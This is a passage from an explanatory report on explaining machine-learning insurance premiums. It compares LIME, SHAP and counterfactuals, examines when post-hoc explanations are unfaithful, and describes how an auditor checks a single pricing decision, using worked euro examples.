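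LIME can expose a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a model that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A claims model that uses adjusters' notes could similarly treat one office's standard opening line as a sign of fraud.

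Delcaillau and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to a prediction for a 19-year-old French driver with a new car and a poor claims record. Their boosted-tree model predicted 0.94 claims a year. LIME ranked the claims record first, while SHAP ranked the age of the car first. Both gave the driver's age little weight, although it was among the model's three most important factors overall. This is not necessarily an error, because a factor can matter on average and still contribute little to one prediction. The exact SHAP ranking deserves little confidence because the calculation used at most four rows of reference data, although the researchers report that other settings made no significant difference.

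### Counterfactuals

The applicant may care less about how the €1,000 divides up than about how to pay less. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and that none of this requires them to understand the model. They proposed searching for the smallest change that would produce the desired result:

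arg min over x′, max over λ, of [ λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the applicant as she is, x′ is an altered version of her, f(x′) is the model's output for that version, and y′ is the output she wants. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the two versions differ. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes the gap between f(x′) and y′. In practice, "max over λ" means the software keeps raising λ until that gap is small enough.

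The result depends on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where xₖ and x′ₖ are the old and new values of factor k. MADₖ is its median absolute deviation, the typical distance between people's values and the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people vary widely on that factor. This measure also tends to produce answers that change only a few factors, which are easier to explain.

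Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. When their distance measure ignored the factors' different scales, the search raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, though such averages normally stop at about 4. After they adjusted for scale, the search raised the average only to 2.9 and also raised the exam score. For black students, the counterfactuals changed their race to white, which showed that the model used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

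In the premium example, suppose the target is €500. Two changes of equal size reach it:

- If the applicant had an ordinary car, she would pay €500.
- If she were 25 or over, she would pay €500.

Both statements are true, but she can act only on the one about the car. The one about age may still help her know when to expect a lower price.

The customer would save €500 by changing cars, not the €170 she might expect from seeing "powerful car: €170" in the SHAP explanation. The figures differ because SHAP compares her with a portfolio in which half the customers already have powerful cars and most are older, while the counterfactual compares her with herself in a different car. Counterfactual savings can't simply be added together, because each change saves €500 on its own but the two together save only €600.

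### Advice for policyholders

Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, tested counterfactuals as advice to insurance customers. They wanted each recommendation to be valid (it lowers the model's prediction to the target), actionable (it changes only what the customer can control), and reliable (the actual claims are likely to meet the target too).

To test reliability, they used conformal prediction, which measures the size of the model's errors on data kept out of training and uses them to put a range around each new prediction. They counted a recommendation as reliable only if the top of its 80% range did not exceed the target.

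The study compared four search methods. WhatIf searches real policyholders with a low enough prediction for those most similar to the customer. NICE starts from one such policyholder and changes the customer's details to match theirs, one at a time. MOC creates altered versions of the customer's details, then repeatedly selects the best and combines them into new ones. DiCE looks for a varied set of altered versions.

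One dataset contained 98,058 synthetic car policies, built to resemble those in a Canadian program that tracks how people drive. Drivers could change three of the nine factors (hard acceleration, hard braking and rush-hour driving). The table shows recommendations for bringing one high-risk driver's predicted claim frequency below 20% a year.

| Change | Predicted claim frequency | Top of the 80% range |
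|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 39% |
| No hard acceleration | 18% | 35% |
| No hard acceleration or braking | 12% | 24% |
| No hard braking or rush-hour driving | 10% | 20% |
| No hard acceleration or braking, and rush-hour driving in the morning instead of the evening | 7% | 18% |

All four changes are valid, but only the last two are reliable. Across 1,000 drivers, at most 3.8% of any technique's recommendations were reliable, and only 0.2% of MOC's were. Reliable recommendations changed 2.7 factors on average, compared with 1.4 for the others, and cut predicted claims by 61% instead of 26%. The larger cut mostly reflects the reliability requirement, because a prediction has to be well below the target for its whole range to fall below it.

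The other dataset contained 57,832 real flood claims from Florida, and the model predicted damage as a share of the insured value. Moving some belongings to a higher floor would cut one owner's predicted damage from 0.46 to 0.31, but the uncertainty range for the new prediction still reached 0.56. The predictions were so uncertain that no recommendation passed the reliability test, and Fernandes Machado and Huang could only favor those with the lowest upper bounds.

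Another flood customer's predicted loss was explained with counterfactuals, SHAP and LIME. Six of SHAP's ten largest contributions came from features the owner couldn't change, such as the building's age, or couldn't know before a flood, such as the cause of the damage. The other four contributions added up to almost zero. Yet in the counterfactuals, changing some of those four features could cut the predicted loss from 0.40 to as little as 0.17.

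One recommendation was to turn a crawlspace into a finished basement and move belongings upstairs, though few flood engineers would advise adding the basement. Fernandes Machado and Huang stress that their counterfactuals describe the fitted model, not cause and effect, so an insurer should have an expert check such advice before sending it to anyone. Odd advice can also reveal weaknesses in a model. In this model, raising a building had less benefit than moving its contents, perhaps because only 14% of the buildings in the training data were raised.

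How much reliability matters depends on what the customer wants. If the insurer sets prices directly from the model, a valid change lowers the premium even if the real risk stays the same. Reliability matters more when the change is expensive, because the customer presumably also wants less flood damage, and the insurer may refit the model before the premium savings cover the cost of the work.

### Choosing a method

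Insurers have practical reasons to use these methods. They can keep a complex model that predicts better than a GLM, though the gain may be small (about 3% on the standard measure of error in the French data). Free software is available, and LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees. Actuaries also knew about Shapley values before SHAP existed. According to Kuo and Lupton, a 1998 paper used them to divide the cost of catastrophe risk between accounts, and US actuarial students have had to read it since 2004. Counterfactuals also let an insurer give a customer useful advice without revealing its formula.

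The right method depends on the question, as the answers for the €1,000 premium show.

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does being under 25 add for someone with her car? | Individual curve | €500 |
| What does being under 25 add on average? | Partial dependence | €300 |
| Why does she pay more than the average customer? | SHAP | €320 for youth, €170 for the car |
| Which factors matter most for drivers much like her? | LIME | Youth and the car, equally |
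| What would bring her premium down to €500? | Counterfactual | An ordinary car, or being 25 or over |

Kuo and Lupton recommend partial dependence for regulators who want to know whether each factor moves the price in a sensible direction. They also suggest that reviewers check each factor's contribution for the safest and riskiest policyholders, where strange results may be easiest to spot.

Researchers disagree about which explanations to give customers. Delcaillau and colleagues consider SHAP and LIME the most suitable methods, because they break a price down much as a GLM does. Fernandes Machado and Huang prefer counterfactuals, because customers want to know what they can change. The better choice depends on the customer's problem. Someone looking for a cheaper policy needs a counterfactual. But if the insurer has recorded the wrong car, the customer is more likely to notice from a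 list of the factors behind the price than from a counterfactual about her age.

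## When do post-hoc explanations differ from the model's actual reasons?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what determined the model's output, whether or not that output was right. If a model overcharges a driver because the insurer recorded the wrong car, a faithful explanation names that car, and she can correct the record. An unfaithful one might give her postcode as the reason, and the mistake would stay in the file.

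To test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, a tester would need to know the true importance of each factor. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that this information is typically missing in real applications, where people use explanation methods because they cannot follow the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

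Testers often check whether an explanation matches the model's actual reasons by removing the factors it ranks highest and seeing how much the output changes. But they have to replace each removed value with another, such as the average or another customer's value, and the result depends on that choice. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) concludes that such tests have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness. Testers can also retrain the model without those factors, but outside reviewers often lack the necessary access, and retraining produces a different model.

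Even full access to a model would not give a single correct explanation against which to check the others. The formula for the €1,000 car premium in the previous section fits on one line, yet the methods gave different answers about youth, each correct for a different question. A question about what determined a premium must also specify whom the customer is being compared with and what happens to the other factors in that comparison.

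### The comparison group

SHAP's shares depend on the background data, and a different background can reverse their order. At the insurer in the previous section, 20% of customers were young and 50% had powerful cars. Suppose a second insurer uses the same formula, 400 + 100Y + 100P + 400YP (Y for youth, P for a powerful car), but sells mainly to students, so 80% of its customers are young and 20% have powerful cars. Age and car are again unrelated, so its average premium is 400 + 80 + 20 + 400 × 0.8 × 0.2, or €564.

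| What the clerk knows about the applicant | Best guess, first insurer | Best guess, second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €510 | €564 |
| Under 25 | €750 | €600 |
| Powerful car | €600 | €900 |
| Both | €1,000 | €1,000 |

At the second insurer, youth adds €36 if the clerk learns it first and €100 if he learns it second, so its share is €68. The car adds €400 or €336, so its share is €368. At the first insurer, youth's share was €320 and the car's was €170. The main reason switches from her age to her car, although the applicant, the formula and the price are the same. Most of the second insurer's customers are young too, so her youth does little to distinguish her from them.

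The same thing can happen within one company. If an insurer updates its background data every year and its customers get younger, its explanations will shift even if the model hasn't changed. Staff who see the shift can't tell whether the model or the customers changed unless they rerun the explanations against the old background data.

Grouping ages into bands, a routine step, can also change the comparison. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then froze it. Patel grouped the ages into three, five or ten bands and gave the model the midpoint of each person's band instead of their age. With three equally wide bands, the model received an age of 29 for everyone under about 41.

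For SHAP, Patel proved that this is the same as explaining the original model for a person of a different age, compared with background people whose ages have also changed. Patel explained the same 120 people's predictions each time. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of them got a substantially different SHAP amount for age while the model still put them in the same income class. A difference counted as substantial if it was larger than nearly all of the variation from rerunning SHAP on unchanged data.

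However, the factor ranking barely changed, and the top three stayed the same. If the result carries over to insurance, age bands would matter more for a letter that gives amounts in euros than for one that only lists the main reasons.

### Inputs that move together

Age and car were unrelated at both insurers, but in real data many inputs are linked. Suppose the formula is

premium = 400 + 200A

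where A is 1 for a large engine and half of the applicants have one. The file also contains a trait B, which the formula ignores but which always equals A. If B stood for being male, every man would have a large engine and no woman would. The average premium is €500, so an applicant with a large engine pays €100 more than average.

One version of SHAP, interventional SHAP, fills in whatever the clerk doesn't know with values from the whole background dataset, ignoring what he does know. Learning B therefore doesn't change what he assumes about A, so his guess stays at €500. This version attributes €100 to A and nothing to B.

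The conditional version fills in the unknown values from people who match the known facts. Everyone with trait B has a large engine, so learning either fact raises the guess to €600, and learning the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives A and B €50 each.

Shapley-based explanations can be interventional or conditional. The interventional version measures how the output changes when someone changes an input to the model, while the conditional version measures how the expected output changes when someone learns a fact about the customer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the choice between them is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanation, and notes that the two versions coincide only when the inputs are independent.

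Researchers have argued for years over which version to use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, held that users must decide, depending on the application, whether to be faithful to the model or to the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) favors the interventional version in court and the conditional one in a hospital. It also shows how to split a conditional share into a direct part and a part that comes through related inputs. In the engine example, all of B's €50 would come through related inputs.

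The choice matters to an auditor looking for discrimination. If the law forbids using B as an input, the interventional result of zero is good evidence that the insurer complied. But the same zero would falsely reassure an auditor checking whether the model used a proxy for B, since A is a perfect one.

The conditional version would alert the auditor to B. But it would also assign €50 to each variable if the formula were 400 + 200B, so it can't show whether the formula uses a forbidden input or a proxy for it. If the insurer has no data on B, B can't appear in either version.

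An auditor with the data can find the €200 gap between people with and without trait B by comparing average premiums. The interventional result then shows that the gap comes from engine size.

Each version also has a technical weakness. The interventional one runs the model on people who don't exist, such as someone with a large engine but without trait B. Suppose training left an extra term in the formula:

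premium = 400 + 200A + 300A(1 − B)

The new term is zero for every real customer, so their prices stay the same. But the model would charge €900 to an applicant with A = 1 and B = 0. Interventional SHAP includes that imaginary applicant in its averages, so it now attributes €175 to A and −€75 to B, and trait B appears to lower the price. These values are faithful to the formula, but they reflect a price that no customer will pay.

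Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection in work on risk management, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum replied that the conditional version confuses association with causation. The conditional version also requires the insurer to estimate how every input depends on the others. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) counts this as a disadvantage because the estimates are hard to make. An insurer with 300 inputs would need a second complicated model to estimate these dependencies.

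### Errors of approximation

Some unfaithful explanations are simply inaccurate. LIME's explanation is only as accurate as its imitation of the model. For the applicant with the €1,000 premium, LIME's formula, 144 + 420Y + 420P, was off by only €16, and its weighted R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) was about 0.93.

Yet the coefficient suggests that she would save €420 by switching to an ordinary car, when she would actually save €500. A plain sum cannot represent the interaction between age and car, so it gets the effect of each wrong even where the price is nearly right.

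A LIME explanation can therefore have a good fit score and still contain a misleading coefficient. Patel found that the fit of LIME's formula stayed almost the same across the different age bands, even where its coefficients changed. Patel treated the score as a diagnostic rather than proof that an explanation is valid.

SHAP software usually works with a sample of the possible calculations, which introduces further errors. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared its results with exact Shapley values for 3,200 cases from six small datasets with six to ten yes-or-no factors. The software ranked all the factors correctly in only 3.5% of cases, and in about 70% it ranked more than four pairs in the wrong order. This is a strict test, because swapping two trivial factors counts as much as swapping the top two. Even so, an insurer should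 be cautious about telling a customer that the third reason for a decision mattered more than the fourth.

### Similar customers, different reasons

If two neighbors have almost the same house and pay almost the same premium, they would expect their insurer to give them similar reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed an early way to test this:

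L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here x is a customer's details, x′ is a slightly altered version of them, and e(x) and e(x′) are the explanations for each, written as lists of numbers. The double bars measure distance. A large L means a tiny change in the details can greatly change the explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the altered version that made this ratio as large as possible. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a simple linear model. With a small neural network, their explanations varied considerably between neighboring cases and often contradicted each other. In a standard dataset of Boston house prices, the search found nearly identical records with clearly different explanations. Because they searched for the worst case, these results show how unstable an explanation can be, but not how often customers would get unstable ones.

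An explanation can be unstable because the model is. Under the car formula, a driver with a powerful car pays €1,000 the day before her 25th birthday and €500 the day after, so a faithful explanation also has to change overnight. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that an explanation meant for debugging should include a model's quirks. If the aim is also to understand the real-world pattern behind the predictions, they want explanations to ignore unstable details, and perhaps to be steadier than the model. An auditor should prefer the debugging kind, since a smoother explanation could hide the jump that needs fixing.

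Explanations can also change when the model and data stay the same, because the software draws random samples. In Patel's 2026 experiment, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when rerun on the same people. In four of the six tests of age bands, LIME's raw coefficient for age changed no more than it did when LIME was rerun. An insurer can make every rerun match by having the software repeat the same random draws, but that only hides the variation.

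LIME is sometimes more stable than SHAP. On data about German credit applicants, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), which scores stability and consistency separately, found LIME the most stable of six methods but the SHAP versions the most consistent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME on artificial data. An insurer would have to test stability on its own model and report whether it changed the inputs or only reran the software.

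### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies in the first detailed study of disagreement between explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

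The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the result. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k factors that two explanation methods have in common. If they share three of their top five, the score is 0.6. Stricter versions count a shared factor only if it also has the same rank, the same direction or both.

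They then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on two datasets arranged in tables, like an insurer's records. One described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven factors each, and the other described 1,000 German credit applicants by 20 factors each. The methods disagreed more on the credit data, perhaps because 20 factors can be ranked in far more ways than seven. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

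The 2025 comparison on German credit data found a similar pattern. The SHAP versions all had the same ten most important factors, but LIME shared only six of them. The SHAP versions would be expected to agree because they are different ways of computing the same thing. Agreement between closely related methods is therefore weak evidence that either is faithful to the model.

Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or did not know what to do. If an insurer's analysts chose this way, the reasons customers received could depend on which method the analysts were used to.

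SHAP and LIME can disagree without either being wrong, because they may be measuring different things, as with the €1,000 premium. Staff should check for this before choosing between them. If two methods measure the same thing and still disagree, at least one is inaccurate, and rerunning the model on altered versions of the customer's data may show which.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

A customer whose explanation lists "annual mileage: +€50" will probably conclude that driving less would save her money. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such conclusions may be no better than guesses. The table gives two invented models in which mileage is the only factor.

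| Annual mileage | Premium, model 1 | Premium, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 km | €400 | €500 |
| 11,000 km | €580 | €620 |
| 12,000 km (the applicant) | €600 | €600 |
| 13,000 km | €620 | €580 |
| 20,000 km | €700 | €600 |

Suppose half the people in the background data drive 4,000 km and half drive 20,000 km. Their average premium is €550 under both models, so SHAP attributes +€50 to the applicant's mileage in each. But driving 1,000 km less would lower her premium by €20 under the first model and raise it by €20 under the second. The SHAP amount depends on prices at 4,000 and 20,000 km, which have little to do with how the premium changes near 12,000 km.

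The theorem covers any attribution method, including SHAP, that meets two conditions. The shares it assigns to the factors must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. And if the model is a sum of separate effects, each factor's share must depend only on that factor's own effect.

The proof also assumes that some of the background data lies outside the range the user is asking about, as the 4,000 and 20,000 km drivers do. And it assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to follow piecewise linear functions (straight lines with bends), so that it can behave one way near the applicant and another way further away.

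Now take any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as whether more driving raises or lowers her price. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the test's chance of detecting a behavior when it is present, and specificity is its chance of ruling the behavior out when it is absent. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no test based on the attribution alone can raise one above 0.5 without the other falling below it.

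The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it doesn't prove that SHAP misleads people about most real models. It also doesn't apply to simple linear models, whose attributions do show the effect of each factor. Neural networks meet its assumptions. Boosted trees, which insurers use more, produce steps instead of bent lines, so the proof as written doesn't cover them, but one could easily build the mileage example out of steps.

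Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real networks too. They trained ten on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether explanations could show if raising a factor slightly would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, though not reliably.

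*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated factors, and finds that giving one share to the whole group avoids the problem. In the car example, an insurer could report that youth and a powerful car together added €490. This explanation would be less detailed, but it would not depend on how SHAP splits the interaction between the two factors.

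An insurer can answer the mileage question more easily by running the model at 11,000 and 13,000 km and comparing the prices. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that repeated runs can answer such questions as reliably as the user wants, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. In one of their examples, with ten factors, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. A computer can easily run a pricing model that many times, and the insurer only has to know what it wants to ask.

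### When the deciding factor gets zero

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values even when the software calculates them exactly. A later paper, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, gives a small example that adapts well to insurance.

A hypothetical home insurer charges members of an employer's scheme €400 wherever they live. Other customers pay €100 in the country and €500 in the city. If the four kinds of customer are equally common, the average premium is €350, so a member who lives in the city pays €50 more than average.

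If the clerk first learns that she is a member, his guess rises by €50, and her address then changes nothing. If he first learns that she lives in the city, his guess rises by €100 to €450, and her membership then lowers it by €50. Averaged over the two orders, membership gets (50 − 50) / 2, or zero, and the city gets (0 + 100) / 2, or €50. Yet her membership alone determines her price, and she would pay the same €400 if she lived in the countryside.

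Huang and Marques-Silva call a factor relevant if it belongs to at least one smallest possible set of facts that guarantees the output whatever the other factors are. For this customer, membership is relevant and the address is not. They then checked every possible input for all 65,536 possible rules that turn four yes-or-no factors into a yes or no.

| Problem found for at least one input | Share of rules |
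|---|---|
| An irrelevant factor gets a nonzero share | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant factor outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant factor gets zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant factor gets zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% |

These percentages overstate the problem for everyday use. A rule is counted if even one of its 16 possible inputs gives a bad result. The most extreme problem, in which every irrelevant factor outranks every relevant one, occurred in more than 1,500 of about a million cases. The calculations also treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, and most of the 65,536 rules look nothing like an insurance model. But the problem isn't confined to invented rules, since irrelevant factors also outranked relevant ones in 3% to 59% of cases in decision trees trained on the six small datasets.

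One reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. The critics answer in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that researchers had promoted Shapley values by claiming that a factor with no influence on a prediction gets zero. The two sides seem to mean different things by "influence". In the home insurance example, SHAP counts the address because it changes what nonmembers pay. But the address doesn't change what this customer pays, which is what the critics care about and presumably what she cares about too.

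Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the average premium that SHAP feeds into Shapley's method of sharing, and by 2025 the critics no longer blamed the method itself. They propose replacing that average with a score of 1 if a set of facts guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, membership would get the full score and the address would get zero.

One study compared factor rankings from nuSHAP, a version of SHAP, with those from ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few factors. The average overlap was 0.05 on coil2000, which contains records of insurance customers, including whether they held a caravan policy. It was 0.37 on a census income dataset and 0.84 on a simple dataset about iris flowers.

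The low overlap is strong evidence that the two definitions produce different reasons on realistic data. If one accepts relevance as the right standard, it also proves that SHAP is wrong. The new scores have drawbacks for pricing, since they no longer divide the premium into euro amounts and someone has to decide how close two premiums must be to count as the same. nuSHAP also checks its guarantees only against a sample of cases, so a guarantee may fail for a customer outside the sample.

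### Is the explanation wrong or the question missing?

Defenders of attribution can reply that a correctly calculated Shapley value is an exact answer to a precise question, and that the fault lies with people who publish the number without the question. At the second insurer, SHAP correctly showed that the applicant's car did more than her age to set her apart from the other customers. Chen and colleagues take a similar position on linked inputs, arguing that which version of the Shapley value to use depends on the application. Even Bilodeau and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics, conclude that users should first define the task precisely.

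The reply works well against several of the problems above. People easily leave the question out, as in an IAIS example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat. The example lists the impact of driving history (40%), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%) on a customer's premium, but gives no comparison group. On the same scale, youth would have a 65% impact on the €1,000 premium at the first insurer and 16% at the second. An insurer could write that the applicant pays €490 more than its average customer in 2026, and that SHAP attributes €320 of this to her age. It could record the background data and the SHAP version in its own files so that someone else could repeat the calculation.

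But stating the question doesn't correct an inaccurate calculation, such as a poor LIME approximation or a SHAP estimate from too few samples. It doesn't make the question useful either. The member of the employer's scheme could receive a precisely worded account of why she pays €50 more than average and still believe, wrongly, that moving to the countryside would lower her premium. If she wants to know how to pay less, the insurer should run the model with a different address, which will show that moving saves her nothing.

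Even a faithful explanation describes only the model, and the model may rely on a feature that predicts losses without affecting them. Suppose careful drivers are more likely to buy dashboard cameras, and a pricing model takes €40 off the premium of anyone who has one. An explanation that attributes €40 to the camera is faithful. But if the insurer reads the €40 as the value of accidents prevented and sends free cameras to all its customers, it may find that careless drivers crash as often as they did before. To learn whether cameras prevent accidents, it would have to give them to a random selection of customers and compare their claims with everyone else's.

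## How is a single decision audited?

The auditor of a single decision checks whether the insurer ran the model it says it ran, whether the data were accurate, and whether the reason it gave the customer matches what the model did. The auditor may be one of the insurer's own validators, a supervisor's examiner, or a court-appointed expert. Most of the work is finding records and rerunning the model, and only a small part depends on methods such as SHAP.

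### The file on a €1,000 premium

Suppose the applicant with the €1,000 car premium complains. She is under 25 and has a powerful car, and the insurer's letter gives "age" as the only reason for the price. An auditor opens the file in October, seven months after the quote.

The auditor first recovers the insurer's records from March: the model version in use, the applicant's answers, any data a vendor added, and any change an employee made to the result. Here the records contain version 3.1, a date of birth from the application form, an engine power from a vendor's vehicle database, and no manual change. The insurer has to save the vendor's data too, because the database may return something different in October.

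The auditor then runs version 3.1 on the saved data and gets €1,000. If the result were €940, the auditor would look for a missing input, a manual surcharge or a mislabeled version, and would have to explain the difference before continuing, because later tests on the wrong model would be worthless. Kuo and Lupton quote a similar idea from US actuarial standards, that another qualified actuary should be able to judge objectively whether a colleague's work is reasonable. They add that for machine learning, knowing the method is not enough, because the result also depends on the data and the training. A saved copy of the finished model is enough to reproduce one premium, but an auditor also needs the training records to judge whether the insurer built a sensible model.

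Next, the auditor compares the date of birth with the applicant's driving license and the engine power with the car's registration. In this file both entries are right. If the vendor's database had listed her car as the sports version of the same model, the correct premium would be €500, and the insurer would owe her a refund however good its explanation was.

The auditor can now recompute the explanation. The insurer recorded that it used SHAP and compared the applicant with all its 2026 customers. With the same settings, the auditor gets the same result. Youth adds €320 and the car adds €170 to the average premium of €510, which supports "age" as the largest factor. If the insurer had not recorded the comparison group, a mismatch would have been weak evidence against the explanation, since a different group can reverse the order of the factors.

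The most informative test is to change the factor named in the letter and rerun the model. If the applicant were 25 or over, her premium would halve to €500, so the insurer's reason is true. But it would also halve if she kept her real age and had an ordinary car, so the reason is incomplete. From "age" alone, she would conclude that she can only wait until she is older. The insurer could have prevented this by adding one sentence to the letter, saying that young drivers with ordinary cars pay €500 and so do older drivers with cars like hers.

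A real model has more inputs. With 40 inputs and one alternative value for each, the auditor can test 40 single changes and 780 pairs of changes, which is little work for a computer. Choosing realistic changes is harder. If the model also uses years since the driving test, raising only the applicant's age to 45 would describe a middle-aged driver who has just passed, so the auditor should record which related inputs changed along with age.

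The insurer must also have been allowed to charge the premium. If it filed its rates with a supervisor, the auditor calculates the premium from the filed plan and checks that it matches the one charged. The auditor also checks all the inputs for any the law forbids, including those that made no difference to this applicant. A 2019 NAIC white paper, as summarized by Kuo and Lupton, adds that each input should have an intuitive or demonstrable relationship to expected losses or expenses. Youth and engine power probably meet that standard, but the extra €400 for having both needs its own evidence, such as claims data on young drivers with powerful cars, which no explanation of the model can supply.

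Finally, the auditor looks up similar customers, because the applicant's own file can't show whether others were priced differently. Version 3.1 should have quoted €1,000 to everyone under 25 with a powerful car. If 60 of 2,000 received €900, something other than the formula lowered their price, perhaps a discount that staff gave to people who phoned.

| Step | Needs records | Needs to run the model | Needs SHAP or LIME |
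|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the version, data and manual changes | Yes | No | No |
| Reproduce the premium | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check the data against documents | Yes | No | No |
| Recompute the explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change a factor and rerun | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compare with filed rates and permitted inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Compare with similar customers | Yes | No | No |

Only one step needs an attribution method, and only because the insurer used one. Changing a factor and rerunning the model is the same calculation as an individual curve or a counterfactual. It gives a price the model would produce and does not depend on a comparison group. SHAP can still save time when a model has 300 inputs and the auditor has to decide which to change first. An insurer that kept a SHAP chart for every customer but overwrote its old models could not complete the second step.

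### When the insurer supplies the explanation

Customers and consumer groups have far less information than this auditor, often only a letter from the company they are complaining about. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two situations in which people ask for explanations. In a cooperative situation, such as when developers look for faults in their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial one, such as when a customer contests a refused loan, the company knows the customer may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge. A dispute over a premium is adversarial, and a SHAP chart that helps the insurer's actuaries may be weak evidence in it.

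Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation helps people trust or contest a decision only if it is true, and that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in the German credit data, using an ordinary opaque model. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but even when they agreed about a patient, SHAP could give quite different explanations for the two models. A company can defend many of these explanations, and an outsider has no principled basis for insisting on a different one.

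An insurer can manipulate the explanation it gives for a decision, so an auditor should test that explanation rather than treat it as independent evidence.

The argument that no single true reason exists is persuasive, but some reasons are still better than others. An insurer could defend "age", "car" or "both" as the reason for the €1,000 premium, and "both" is the most complete. It could not defend "postcode", because the premium would stay at €1,000 whatever postcode the auditor tried.

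Bordt and colleagues also argue that explanations become useless once an examiner can query the model. Even the most basic check of an explanation requires running the model, and an examiner who can do that could test the model directly for discrimination or other problems. This argument works for a supervisor studying a whole model, but it goes too far for a single complaint, where the insurer owes the customer an explanation. If the law entitles the customer to know the procedure "actually applied", as the EU's Court of Justice has held, someone has to check whether the reason the insurer gave is true.

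### How many letters would outsiders need?

Customers could try to check an insurer's explanations by pooling the letters they receive. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases this would take. They assume an auditor who sees the model's yes-or-no decision and the explanation for each customer in a random sample, but who cannot submit other cases to the model.

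In their framework, an explanation consists of a region, which describes a group of similar customers, and a simple rule for everyone in it. Suppose an insurer tells a rejected applicant that it refuses drivers under 25 with powerful cars. The region is young drivers with powerful cars, and the rule is "refuse". The explanation's error, called the local loss, is

L(E, f, x) = the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree

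Here x is the customer, f is the model and E is the explanation method. If the model in fact accepts 15% of young drivers with powerful cars, the loss is 0.15. The auditor chooses a threshold, γ, such as 0.1, and tries to estimate the share of all customers whose explanations have a loss of at least γ.

To measure the loss, the auditor needs to see other people from the same region. The difficulty therefore depends on λ, the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases an auditor needs grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. With too few cases, every possible auditor will meet some model and explanation method for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also described an auditing procedure that succeeds with a number of cases on the order of

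1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

leaving out logarithmic factors. The auditor accepts a relative error of ε₁ in the threshold and an error of ε₂ in the estimated share.

This quickly becomes impractical as the insurer uses more facts to describe the region. In the example, 10% of the insurer's customers are young and have powerful cars, so a consumer group would need about 300 letters to find 30 of them. If the insurer instead used ten yes-or-no facts, each true of half its customers and unrelated to the others, one customer in 1,024 would match and the group would need about 31,000 letters. With 20 such facts, it would need about 31 million.

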